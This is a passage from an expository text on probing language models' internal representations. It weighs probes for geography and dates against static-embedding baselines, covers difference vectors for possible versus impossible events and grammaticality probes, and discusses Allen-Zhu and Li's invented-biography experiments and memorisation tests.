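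In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a probe predicted the latitude of street intersections with an R² of 0.99 from a trained network and 0.53 from a random one. But the trained network could have learned only which names go together. Comparing it with a random network can't rule this out, so static embeddings, which also capture which names go together, are a useful second baseline.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, trained the same kind of ridge probe on static embeddings. The study used Gurnee and Tegmark's released data on world places and historical figures, with the same training and test split. For names of several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors. The probes reached an R² of 0.47 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the embeddings. When Barenholtz retested Llama 2 7B, probes on that model reached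 0.87 and 0.78.

Averaging combines the contexts of different things that share a name, such as Georgia the country and Georgia the American state. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has static vectors for identified entities as well as for words, so the country and the state each have their own. Entity vectors were available for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and the table compares all the sources on those names only.

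| Source | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

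By R², the entity vectors did about as well as Llama 2 on year of death and matched Pythia, a smaller language model, on places. But their median error on places was twice as large as Pythia's. R² can hide such a difference because it squares the errors. Nine errors of 1 and one of 10 have a squared total of 109, about the same as ten errors of 3.3. Pythia probably places most names fairly well and a few very badly, while the entity vectors are moderately wrong about most. An error of 2,448 km is roughly the distance from Paris to Moscow.

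These results weaken a common inference. For example, the 2024 philosophy paper *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* took the orderly layout of places in Llama 2 to suggest something beyond statistical association.

 

The words behind the signal are often easy to recognise. Barenholtz looked for common words whose GloVe vectors are most similar to those of place names in one part of the world. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places to the American universities "ucla" and "purdue". Southern places were closer to "madagascar" and "dengue". A weighted sum over many such associations gives a rough position, even though none of these words specifies a coordinate.

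The same baseline can test claims about other properties. Researchers had reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion concepts rather than just emotion words, partly because their probes worked on stories that never name the emotion. On similar stories about twelve emotions, averaged word vectors gave the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Other words in a story can indicate the emotion. For example, a story about a desperate man can avoid the word "desperate" but still mention his arrest, his lost job and the wife who left him.

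### Sorting places into countries

A predictor can achieve a high R² on world places with much less information than a map contains. The invented example below has three places in each of two countries. One predictor uses only the average latitude of each country, and the other uses only the north-south order of places within each country.

| Country | True latitude | Knows only the country | Knows only the order |
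|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| A | 12 | 12 | 32 |
| A | 14 | 12 | 34 |
| B | 50 | 52 | 30 |
| B | 52 | 52 | 32 |
| B | 54 | 52 | 34 |
| R² | | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Nearly all the variation in latitude is between the two countries, so the predictor scores almost perfectly even though it does not separate north from south within either one.

The real data have the same structure. Barenholtz built a predictor that assigns each place the average coordinates of the training places in its true country. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any language model's. Barenholtz also replaced the Llama 2 7B probe's prediction for each place with the average prediction for its true country. This removed all the probe's information about positions within countries, yet R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93.

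To measure the ordering within countries directly, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predictions and the true values, then computed the correlation between the two sets of differences. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions follow the true positions within countries perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. For historical figures, the calculation used centuries instead of countries.

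| Source | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries | Year of death within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Llama 2 orders places within countries better than the static vectors do, but still poorly. None of the representations predicts well who died earlier within a century. This is a weaker criticism than the poor ordering within countries, because the dates span nearly 2,800 years. Putting every figure in the right century would already give a good timeline, and a predictor that uses only the century gets an R² that rounds to 1.

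The probe may also understate what Llama 2 represents about positions within countries. Training minimises the total squared error, so the probe mostly learns to tell countries apart. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a place's country could linearly predict, then trained a new probe on the rest. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the static vectors could linearly predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. Much of the information about positions within countries therefore can't be linearly predicted from the static vectors.

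Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for the United States support the same conclusion, since they reached an R² of 0.80 to 0.86 within a single country. But a model could get much of that score by sorting places into states, as it can on the world map by sorting them into countries. In New York City, where the places are more obscure, R² fell to 0.36 even for the largest model.

### Leaving out a continent

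If a probe only learns where each group of places belongs, it should fail on a group missing from its training data. Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn, and did the same with five periods of history. The table shows R² over all the predictions for the missing groups.

| Source | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | −0.52 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
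| Word2Vec, words averaged | −0.40 | −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | −0.03 | −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia 2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.19 |

On places, every source did worse than always predicting the average. When the Americas were missing, Llama 2's median error in longitude was about 152 degrees, roughly the difference in longitude between Chicago and Afghanistan. On dates, the two language models did slightly better than always predicting the average, but the static vectors did not.

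The failure on continents shows that the probe learned much of the world's layout from its labels, but the model may still have a map. A probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes far outside its training range. If a model encodes position in waves, as Karkada and colleagues describe, weights that turn the waves into a straight line across Europe, Africa and Asia need not do so across the Atlantic. A model could therefore represent the globe well in a curved form and still fail this test. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did much better than chance when only one country was left out, which is an easier test because the country's neighbours remain in the training data.

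### What the language model adds

Entity vectors have an advantage over Llama 2 in this comparison because each Georgia has its own vector, while Llama 2 has to infer from the name which one is meant. Wikipedia2Vec was also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz therefore presents the entity vectors as proof that fixed associations can produce most of the score, not as a fair comparison with a language model.

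Llama 2's layers make a place's coordinates easier to decode from its name. Before the first layer, R² for coordinates was about 0.5, the same as for averaged word vectors, and by layer 24 it was 0.88. Averaging the input vectors of all the pieces of a name raised R² only to between 0.53 and 0.60, so most of the gain came from the layers. They may identify the place and retrieve more associations with it, or they may assemble something closer to a map. Barenholtz writes that the comparisons cannot fully separate these explanations, and does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world. The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better on the missing continents.

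A representation that comes from word counts can still be useful. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models use the circular arrangement of the months to add months to a date. If a model does this, the arrangement serves partly as a calendar, whatever statistics produced it.

The evidence that models use the information is weaker for places and dates. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama 2 7B whose activation follows the release date of songs, films and books. Fixing the neuron at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a work appeared. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the spatial representations of two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that, in this work, pushing a city's activations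 away from its true coordinates made the model much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only a little. But the edits could have damaged a simple country label, since a model can name a city's country without a map.

Ernest Davis, whom Marcus consulted, suggested asking the model for distances between cities. Gurnee and Tegmark's plot of the world puts a number of North American cities in the Atlantic. If the model uses those positions, it should give the wrong distance from one of these cities to a city that the plot places correctly. Davis bet that it would not. The probe may have caused some of the misplacements, since predicting a point between Europe and America reduces its expected squared error when a city could be in either. Editing a city's encoded position and asking the model for several distances would avoid that problem.

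Another approach is to test a model on places it has never read about. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using text from Airbnb listings, and withheld whole areas of each city. Models that received the coordinates as text were best at reproducing descriptions from their training data. In the withheld areas, models did better when they received the location in a form that puts nearby points close together. Remembering places and inferring what an unfamiliar place is like are therefore separate abilities, and names well known from Wikipedia mainly test memory.

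Barenholtz recommends test items whose location differs from what the surrounding words suggest. For example, a text might describe a town in Chile that Norwegian fishermen founded, with Norwegian street names, a wooden church and a shop selling dried cod. Averaging the word vectors would shift the town's predicted location towards Norway. A model that represents the location given in the text should place the town on the coast of South America, closer to Buenos Aires than to Oslo.

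## Possible and impossible events: probing for common sense

Most people know that ice cools a drink, that snow would work too although few people use it, and that fire would not. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for this kind of knowledge in the activations of language models, whereas commonsense benchmarks score only the answers. They sorted events into four categories:

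- Probable: someone cools a drink with ice.
- Improbable: someone cools a drink with snow, which is possible but uncommon.
- Impossible: someone cools a drink with fire, which would break a law of nature.
- Inconceivable: someone cools a drink with yesterday. We can't even ask whether this is possible, because "yesterday" isn't the kind of thing that can be used on a drink.

### What sentence probabilities miss

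Earlier studies had compared the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, each calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its words in turn. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, did this with five models of up to 30 billion parameters. Some of their pairs swapped a person and an object, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The models gave the sensible sentence the higher probability in 93% to 98% of these pairs, but in only 74% to 84% when both nouns were people, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". People's ratings favoured the expected sentence in 95% of the pairs with two people.

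The models did much worse when the possible event was unusual and the impossible one used a word related to the context. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" with the same sentence ending in "brake". Explorers don't usually give out parking tickets, but a brake can't, though the word is related to cars. On pairs like this, all 35 models gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and smaller models often did better than larger ones. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on which words are related and which events are typical, rather than on knowledge of the world.

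But a sentence's probability depends on more than the event it describes. Kauf and colleagues found that swapping the two nouns changed people's ratings a great deal but left the models' scores fairly similar. Across pairs, the models' scores for the two sentences had correlations of 0.57 to 0.95, so the scores depended largely on the individual words. A model might represent an event as impossible and still give the sentence a high probability because its words are common.

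### Computing a difference vector

Lepori and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that separates two categories. For probable and impossible events, the method works as follows.

1. Take pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, so that one describes a probable event and the other an impossible one.
2. Record the activations for the full stop at the end of each sentence, at one layer. By that point the model has read the whole sentence.
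3. Subtract the activations for the impossible sentence from those for the probable one.
4. Average the results over all n pairs.

The average is the difference vector:

v̄ = (1/n) Σ (r⁺ᵢ − r⁻ᵢ)

where r⁺ᵢ and r⁻ᵢ are the activations for the probable and impossible sentences of pair i. To classify a new pair, the researchers take a weighted sum of each sentence's activations, with v̄ as the weights. The sentence with the higher total counts as the probable one.

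Suppose a layer had two activations and we had only two pairs to learn from. These numbers are invented.

| Event | Probable version | Impossible version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a bridge out of steel or soup | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Baking a cake inside an oven or a freezer | (5, 3) | (4, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Average | | | (2, 1) |

Suppose the sentence about cooling a drink with ice has the activations (2, 4), and the one with fire has (1, 0). Their totals are 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8 for ice and 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 for fire, so the method correctly picks ice. The difference from the bridge pair alone would have given 2 for ice and 3 for fire. Averaging helps because features specific to bridges and soup tend to cancel out over many pairs.

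A difference vector is a simple linear probe. Its weights come from subtraction and averaging rather than from a search for the best fit, so it is less able to memorise its examples. Its task is also easier than that of most probes, because it only has to rank two sentences and doesn't need a cut-off for judging one sentence alone.

### Transfer to other sentences

The researchers computed a separate vector for each of the six pairs of categories, using sentences written by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman. They used the same sentences to choose the layer, then tested the vectors on three other collections, from Kauf and colleagues and from groups led by Brandon Goulding and Mariana Vega-Mendoza.

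| Collection | Example | What differs from the original sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Goulding | Someone is about to be born with 2 wings. | Breaks a law of biology rather than physics |
| Vega-Mendoza | The scientific research was funded by the microscope. | Puts a thing where the verb needs a person |
| Kauf and colleagues | The laptop bought the teacher. | Reverses the nouns of a sensible sentence |

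They tested eleven models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of OLMo 2 and two of Gemma 2. They compared the difference vectors with three baselines: sentence probability, random directions, and principal components, which are the directions along which a model's activations vary most on ordinary Wikipedia text. The random directions and principal components went through the same selection procedure as the difference vectors, so they had the same chance to benefit from a layer that happened to score well.

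In the five models with at least two billion parameters, the difference vectors matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories in the new collections, and they beat the other two baselines. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), a press release about the study, reports that the vectors were roughly 85% accurate even for the most similar categories, such as improbable and impossible events.

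The vectors transferred less well in the six smaller models, where sentence probability separated probable from inconceivable sentences better than the vector did. The vector for these categories came from sentences such as "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh", which uses an abstract noun where a physical object is needed. In the laptop sentence, an object does something only a person can do. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the smaller models have no single direction that reliably covers both kinds of violation. The break at two billion parameters is rough because only eleven models were tested and four of the six small ones are versions of GPT-2 from 2019. Older training data may explain part of the gap.

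### Which simpler explanations fail

A model might mark an event as probable just because it has often read that sentence. Hu, Sosa and Ullman estimated that the sentences in all four of their categories are about equally frequent in ordinary text, which counts against this kind of memorisation. The model could still be relying on word associations, since "drink" may appear near "ice" more often than near "fire".

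The reversed sentences rule out the simplest kind of association. Averaged static embeddings recovered much of the information about places and dates, but they cannot separate a sentence from its reversal, because both contain the same words. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", for example, have the same average. A difference vector that separates such pairs has to draw on information about who did what.

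That information could still be a surface regularity. Kauf and colleagues also tested a much simpler program, the Structured Distributional Model. It looks up which words usually serve as the subject or object of a verb, averages their static embeddings and checks how closely the nouns in the sentence resemble that average. It chose the right sentence in 90% of the teacher and laptop pairs, but did no better than chance on pairs like the nanny and the boy. A model can learn from text what kinds of nouns a verb requires, for instance that whoever buys something must be a living being. It will then reject new sentences about lamps that buy doctors, even if it represents nothing about money or ownership.

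Kauf and colleagues' own results suggest that part of the signal was this narrow. Probes trained on the teacher and laptop pairs were almost perfect on other pairs of that type, but much less accurate when both nouns were people. Probes trained only on active sentences also did much worse on passive ones. Training on both forms solved that problem, so only some of the information about plausibility in the activations depends on the form of the sentence.

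The collection from Vega-Mendoza's group tests whether the difference vectors only track how related the words are. In its hardest pairs, such as one in which either a traveller or a microscope funds scientific research, the more related word appears in the impossible sentence. Sentence probability systematically favoured the impossible sentence, while the difference vectors were reliable. But the principal components also did well on these pairs, although they come from ordinary text and nobody designed them to separate possible from impossible events. This is probably because the possible sentence always ends with a person and the impossible one with a thing, a difference that may be prominent in a model's activations.

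A direction that tracked only whether the last noun is a person would fail on the reversed sentences, because "The laptop bought the teacher" ends with a person. Only the difference vectors did well on both sets, but each set required a different vector. The vector for improbable and inconceivable events worked on the original sentences, and the vector for probable and inconceivable events worked on the reversed ones. The second vector therefore tracks more than whether the last noun is a person, but the first might not.

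These controls also leave out the distinction closest to common sense, between improbable events like cooling a drink with snow and impossible ones like cooling it with fire. Lepori and colleagues class the laptop, the microscope and the brake as inconceivable, although the earlier studies called such events impossible. Of the three new collections, only the one from Goulding's group has both improbable events and events that break a law of nature, and the group did not design its pairs to rule out word associations. "Clean a cloud", for example, is an unusual phrase as well as an impossible task. Lepori and colleagues did not test static embeddings, so we don't know how much of the 85% accuracy such associations could explain.

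### The order in which distinctions emerge

Lepori and colleagues also tracked when each distinction became readable. They compared models of different sizes, successive layers of the same model, and saved copies of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its training. The order was the same each time:

1. Inconceivable events against all others
2. Probable against impossible
3. Probable against improbable
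4. Improbable against impossible

Young children also find it hard to tell improbable events from impossible ones. Their similarity to the models is suggestive, but any learner might separate very different sentences before similar ones, whatever it represents about the events. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the models may first recognise inconceivable sentences by whether their nouns fit their verbs.

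To find out what the vectors track, the researchers compared them with people's ratings of sentences. The direction between probable and improbable events correlated with ratings of how likely an event is. The direction between impossible and inconceivable events correlated with ratings of how easy a sentence is to picture and how strongly it evokes physical objects or places. Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may also use imagination to tell these categories apart. A simpler reading is that the second direction reflects the presence of abstract nouns like "yesterday" and "sigh", which make the sentences inconceivable.

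The direction between improbable and impossible events is the hardest to interpret. It correlated with how likely an event is, how easy it is to picture, whether the sentence makes sense and even whether it is grammatical.

### Matching human disagreement

People don't always agree about what is possible. Some consider it impossible to clean a floor with a hat, while others consider it only unlikely. If a model's activations place sentences about such events between the two categories, they contain more information than the labels that experts assigned.

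To test this, Lepori and colleagues described each sentence by three numbers, its totals on the vectors for probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable. They trained a small classifier to predict from these numbers what share of people would choose each category, leaving each sentence out of the training data when predicting its result. They trained another classifier on sentence probability. The table shows examples for Gemma 2 9B, with the share of people who called each event possible.

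| Someone is about to… | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from sentence probability | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| clean a road | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

Predictions from the difference vectors match people's judgments much more closely than sentence probabilities do. Sentence probability hardly distinguishes staying awake for five hours from staying awake for five years. Across the three collections of human judgments, the vectors also do better than random directions and principal components, which also supply three numbers per sentence.

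In the press release, Michael Lepori says that where people were split evenly, "the models were assigning roughly 50% probability as well". These probabilities came from the added classifier, which was trained on people's answers to the other sentences. The language model's activations gave the classifier a good scale to use, but the researchers did not measure the language model's own confidence.

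### Steering the model's text

A direction could separate the categories without affecting what the model writes, so Lepori and colleagues added difference vectors to the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B while the models completed 30 sentence openings. Without an added vector, Gemma completed "Someone fixed the car with a" with phrases such as "hammer and a screwdriver". With the vector for improbable events, its completions included "rubber band" and "piece of wood". The vector for impossible events produced "broken mirror", and the one for inconceivable events produced "smile".

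Other completions were less convincing. When Llama was steered towards inconceivable events, its text still described people hitting the ball with a bat or a club, and some of Gemma's text broke down into stray symbols. The original model generally assigned the lowest probability to text steered towards inconceivable events, followed by impossible and then improbable ones.

Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They compared steering only with no intervention. Without a random control like the one Elazar and colleagues used on BERT, they can't rule out that the edits produced less probable text just by damaging the model. It would also help to add the vector for probable events to a sentence about cooling a drink with fire. If the model then wrote that the drink was cold, the direction would affect how the model interprets the event as well as which words it chooses.

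### Form, meaning and grammar

Two other studies found that probes can do better than a model's outputs. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs of sentences. One pair tests grammar ("Mice are hurting a waiter" against "Mice was hurting a waiter"), and another tests meaning ("Helmet can absorb shocks" against "Cap can absorb shocks"). They tested the same knowledge in three ways, by asking the model which option was right, comparing the probabilities of the two sentences, and training a linear probe to label each sentence from the activations.

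Probes scored highest, followed by probabilities and then direct questions. On syntax, probes reached 97% and direct questions 56.1%. He et al. describe this as a gap between competence, the knowledge a model has, and performance, how well it uses that knowledge in a task. All three methods scored higher on grammar than on meaning.

The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled sentences from the same collections, while the other methods had no such practice. He and colleagues tried to correct for this by training probes on a fixed random vector for each sentence:

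corrected score = score × (1 + (0.5 − random score) / 0.5)

If the probe on random vectors scores 0.6, for example, the real score is multiplied by 0.8. But a random vector contains no information about the words in a sentence, so this baseline can show only whether a probe benefits from recognising repeated sentences, not whether it has learned which words tend to appear in the correct ones. Averaged word vectors would be a better check, at least for the pairs that test meaning.

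Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, avoided much of this problem by training and testing on very different sentences. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies, then tested it on grammar benchmarks written by people. The probe did better than sentence probability on all three English benchmarks and also worked in languages it wasn't trained on. On a Swedish benchmark with Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored a randomly chosen grammatical sentence higher than an ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for sentence probability.

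The same probe did worse than sentence probability on plausibility, including on the sentences from Kauf and colleagues. This result also matters for Lepori's vectors, because a direction that separates possible from impossible events might only detect that something is wrong with a sentence. Wang and colleagues show that bad grammar and implausible events are at least partly separate in a model's activations, so a single signal for odd sentences is unlikely to explain both results. But they did not test Lepori's vectors, and the one for improbable and impossible events did correlate with grammaticality.

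### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

Suppose a probe correctly identifies the sentence about the brake as impossible, but the model assigns it a higher probability than the one about the explorer. This needn't be a mistake, because the model's task is to predict text, and its training data includes fantasy, jokes and errors. "Brake" is also a common word in text about cars. The model may use the information that the event is impossible, but the related word may affect the probability more.

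A wrong answer to a direct question is stronger evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, but the model may have failed to follow the question. He and colleagues tested this indirectly by comparing each model with its chat version, which is further trained to follow instructions. The probes did about equally well on both, but the chat versions were better at answering questions about grammar. This suggests that the original models already contained the information and that the further training helped them report it. This explanation is less convincing for meaning, because the chat versions were hardly better at answering questions about it.

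The model may also contain the information without using it. The chess models, for example, made illegal moves even though their last layer had enough information to rule them out. Or the probe may have learned the distinction from its own labels. An intervention can help tell these cases apart. If shifting the activations along the probe's direction changes the model's answer about whether fire can cool a drink, and random shifts of the same size do not, the model can use that information.

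The word "competence" comes from linguistics, where it refers to the knowledge of grammar that a speaker still has when she is tired and makes a mistake. We credit her with that knowledge because she gets the same sentence right on other occasions. We should likewise credit a model with competence if it performs some task using the information that the probe found.

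## Invented biographies: telling memorised text from usable facts

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, so a language model that gives the right date must have learned it from text. The training data may have contained the question with its answer, or only a biography from which the model has to extract the date. Deleting the question and retraining the model would not establish which, because a version in French or broken English might remain. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing the people, so they knew every sentence about those people in the training data.

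### Reciting a biography without being able to answer questions

Allen-Zhu and Li generated 100,000 people with unique names and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They drew these facts at random, except that the place of work was always the employer's headquarters. Each biography had six sentences, one per fact, and each fact had about 50 sentence templates. One biography is about Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. Her name appears once, at the start, and the facts come in the same order in every biography.

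The researchers trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters only on these biographies, repeating them 540 times. It could then predict the start of each fact in a biography with more than 99% accuracy. To test whether it could also answer questions, they trained it further on six questions about each person in half of the population, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then asked the same questions about the other half, whose biographies were in the training data but who had not appeared in any of the training questions.

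The model answered the questions it was trained on almost perfectly, but it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other people. It got a third of the birth dates right and averaged about 5% on the other five facts. The birth date was the only fact that directly followed the name. A model more than five times as large, which read the biographies 1,350 times, also failed.

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the original model on five biographies per person, which gave the same facts in different wording and sentence order. On the same test, this model correctly answered 96.6% of the questions about people it had never been asked about.

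### Reading a fact at each position in the biography

Both models had memorised the biographies, so the difference had to be in how they stored the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li looked for that difference with a position probe.

1. Feed a biography to the trained model.
2. Find the six positions directly before a fact, such as the word "on" in "was born on".
3. Record the activations of the last layer at each of these positions.
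4. Train linear classifiers to predict all six facts from each position, which gives 36 tasks.
5. Test the classifiers on people who were not in their training data.

Training the probe may slightly adjust the vectors the model assigns to its input words, but the rest of the model stays fixed. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore call their probes nearly linear.

A probe should always succeed at the position directly before a fact, because the model is about to output that fact, so the informative positions are earlier ones. If a probe can predict Anya's employer right after "Anya Briar Forger was born on", the model has connected the employer with her name. If it succeeds only just before "Meta", the model may need the whole preceding text to produce the employer. Allen-Zhu and Li describe this as the "flawed logic" that somebody born on October 2, 1996 who went to MIT must work for Meta.

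The table shows how often the probe predicted the beginning of two facts from the first of the six positions, before the biography had stated any fact. The last column gives the model's accuracy on questions about all six facts.

| Biographies per person | Birth city | Employer | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 5.9% | about 2% | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 19.2% | 21.4% | 4.4% |
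| Five wordings, in the standard order | 44.6% | 5.5% | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 58.0% | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, in random orders | 100% | 99.9% | 96.6% |
| Guessing the most common value | 2.5% | 1.5% | |

With one biography in the standard order, the probe did little better than guessing until the position directly before the fact, where it reached nearly 100% accuracy. With five reworded and reordered biographies, it predicted every fact almost perfectly from the first position.

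In the second row, the probe improved even though the answers got worse, because random ordering puts the birth city first in one biography out of six, and there the probe only has to read what the model is about to output. Succeeding in those cases and guessing in the rest would give about 19% accuracy, so the model had hardly connected the city with the name.

The order of facts matters because it determines what a model can use to predict the next one. If the employer always follows the university and the subject, those earlier facts together identify the person as well as the name does. When the order varies, the employer sometimes comes first, and then only the name predicts it. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled the sentences but always kept the birth date before the birth city. Probes then predicted the city much better once the biography had stated the date, so the model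 had partly attached the city to the date instead of the person.

### Reading a fact from the name alone

The position probe still uses words from the biography, so its predictions might partly depend on a phrase such as "was born on". In the name probe, the model receives only a person's full name, between a start marker and an end marker. A linear classifier is then trained to predict each of the six facts from the last layer's activations at the end marker. This probe is allowed to adjust the input vectors somewhat more than the position probe, because a bare name is unlike anything the model read in training.

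Across the differently trained models, the name probe's accuracy closely followed accuracy on questions. Further training on questions worked when a linear probe could read the facts from the name, but otherwise no amount of it helped.

Some of this agreement is to be expected, since training on questions also uses half of the people to teach the model to get from a name to a fact. The probe locates the problem because it doesn't involve questions. In the model with one biography per person, the facts still could not be read from the name, so that model did not just misunderstand the questions.

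A model can learn usable facts about a person from a single biography if it also sees varied biographies of other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five varied biographies each. The original people still had one biography each, with its sentences in random order. After training on questions about the celebrities only, the model correctly answered 86.8% of the questions about the original people, up from 4.4% without the celebrities. The probes showed that it now also attached the original people's facts to their names. Replacing the celebrities with text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect, so the model seems to learn how to store this kind of fact from similar biographies.

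Accuracy also depends on when the questions are introduced. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the training text from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one biography per person.

### What control over the training data adds

Static word embeddings contain much of what probes on Llama 2 can recover about places, because place names often appear near words from their region. But the invented people's facts are independent of their names, so nothing in the name "Anya Briar Forger" can reveal where she studied. The probe can't have memorised the answers either, since it was tested on people outside its own training data. Any accuracy above chance must therefore come from what the model learned from the biographies.

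The experiment also includes its own baseline, because the same probe, applied to the same names and facts in a model of the same design, succeeds or fails depending on how the training text presented the facts. With a model trained on the internet, nobody can rerun the training with one feature changed, so researchers have to guess why a probe succeeds.

Allen-Zhu and Li changed the training text, which changed both where the facts were stored and whether the model could answer. They did not intervene on the activations, for instance by swapping those for one name with those for another to see whether the answers changed to match. The models were also small, and "usable" here means only that the model can use a fact from a biography to answer a simple question. That is one part of understanding in the working sense, and a model could do it without representing what it is to be born in Princeton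 or to work for Meta.

### The same gap in large models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a smaller version of this gap in models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They tested only the behaviour of 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They did not use probes because the activations of models like GPT-5 are not public, and because they consider it an open question whether internal methods reliably show that a model has stored a fact.

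To test whether a model has stored a fact, they gave it the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the fact appears. The model had to complete the sentence, or answer a question placed after the text. To test whether it knows the fact, they asked four questions without the text. Two follow the direction of the source, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reverse it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Each model gave eight responses to every question q, and

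g(q) = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses)

A fact counts as encoded if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two tasks that include the text, and as known if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four questions that don't.

The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. The definitions create part of this gap, because a model needs one success to count as having encoded a fact and four to count as knowing it. If it passed each question 90% of the time and the questions were independent, it would count as knowing only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the facts. But the definitions don't explain why direct recall failed more often for facts from less visited pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited. Of the encoded facts, it could directly recall 84.6% in the first group and 63.3%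 in the second.

This fits the biography experiments, since the internet describes famous people and places in many different ways, but it does not confirm them. Popular facts also appear more often, and nobody outside the companies can check how the training text presented those facts.

When models designed to write out intermediate thoughts did so before answering, they could state 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not state directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. None of the questions should require several steps of reasoning, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that the extra text mainly helps a model find what it has stored. If so, a wrong answer to a direct question is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact.

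### Measuring word-for-word memorisation

Researchers usually test for word-for-word memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) uses a common version of this test, with passages of 64 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model receives the first 32 tokens and continues the passage, always choosing the token to which it assigns the highest probability. A passage is extractable, and counts as memorised, if the model's next 32 tokens match the original exactly.

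The test is quick, but it requires access to the training data, which few developers release. Most such research, including this study, so far relies on a small number of open models such as Pythia. Dentan and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models memorise up to 1% of their training data.

A model can pass this test without being able to use what it has memorised. The model that had read one biography per person could recite the biographies but answer hardly any questions about them. A model can also pass without having memorised the passage. For example, a passage that begins by counting from 1 to 16 probably goes on to 17, so a model could continue it correctly without ever having seen it.

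A stricter definition, called counterfactual memorisation, avoids that error. In this sense, a model has memorised a passage if it completes the passage after training on it, but would not have done so if the passage had been left out of the training data. Measuring this means training further models without the passages in question, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

### Guessed and recalled passages

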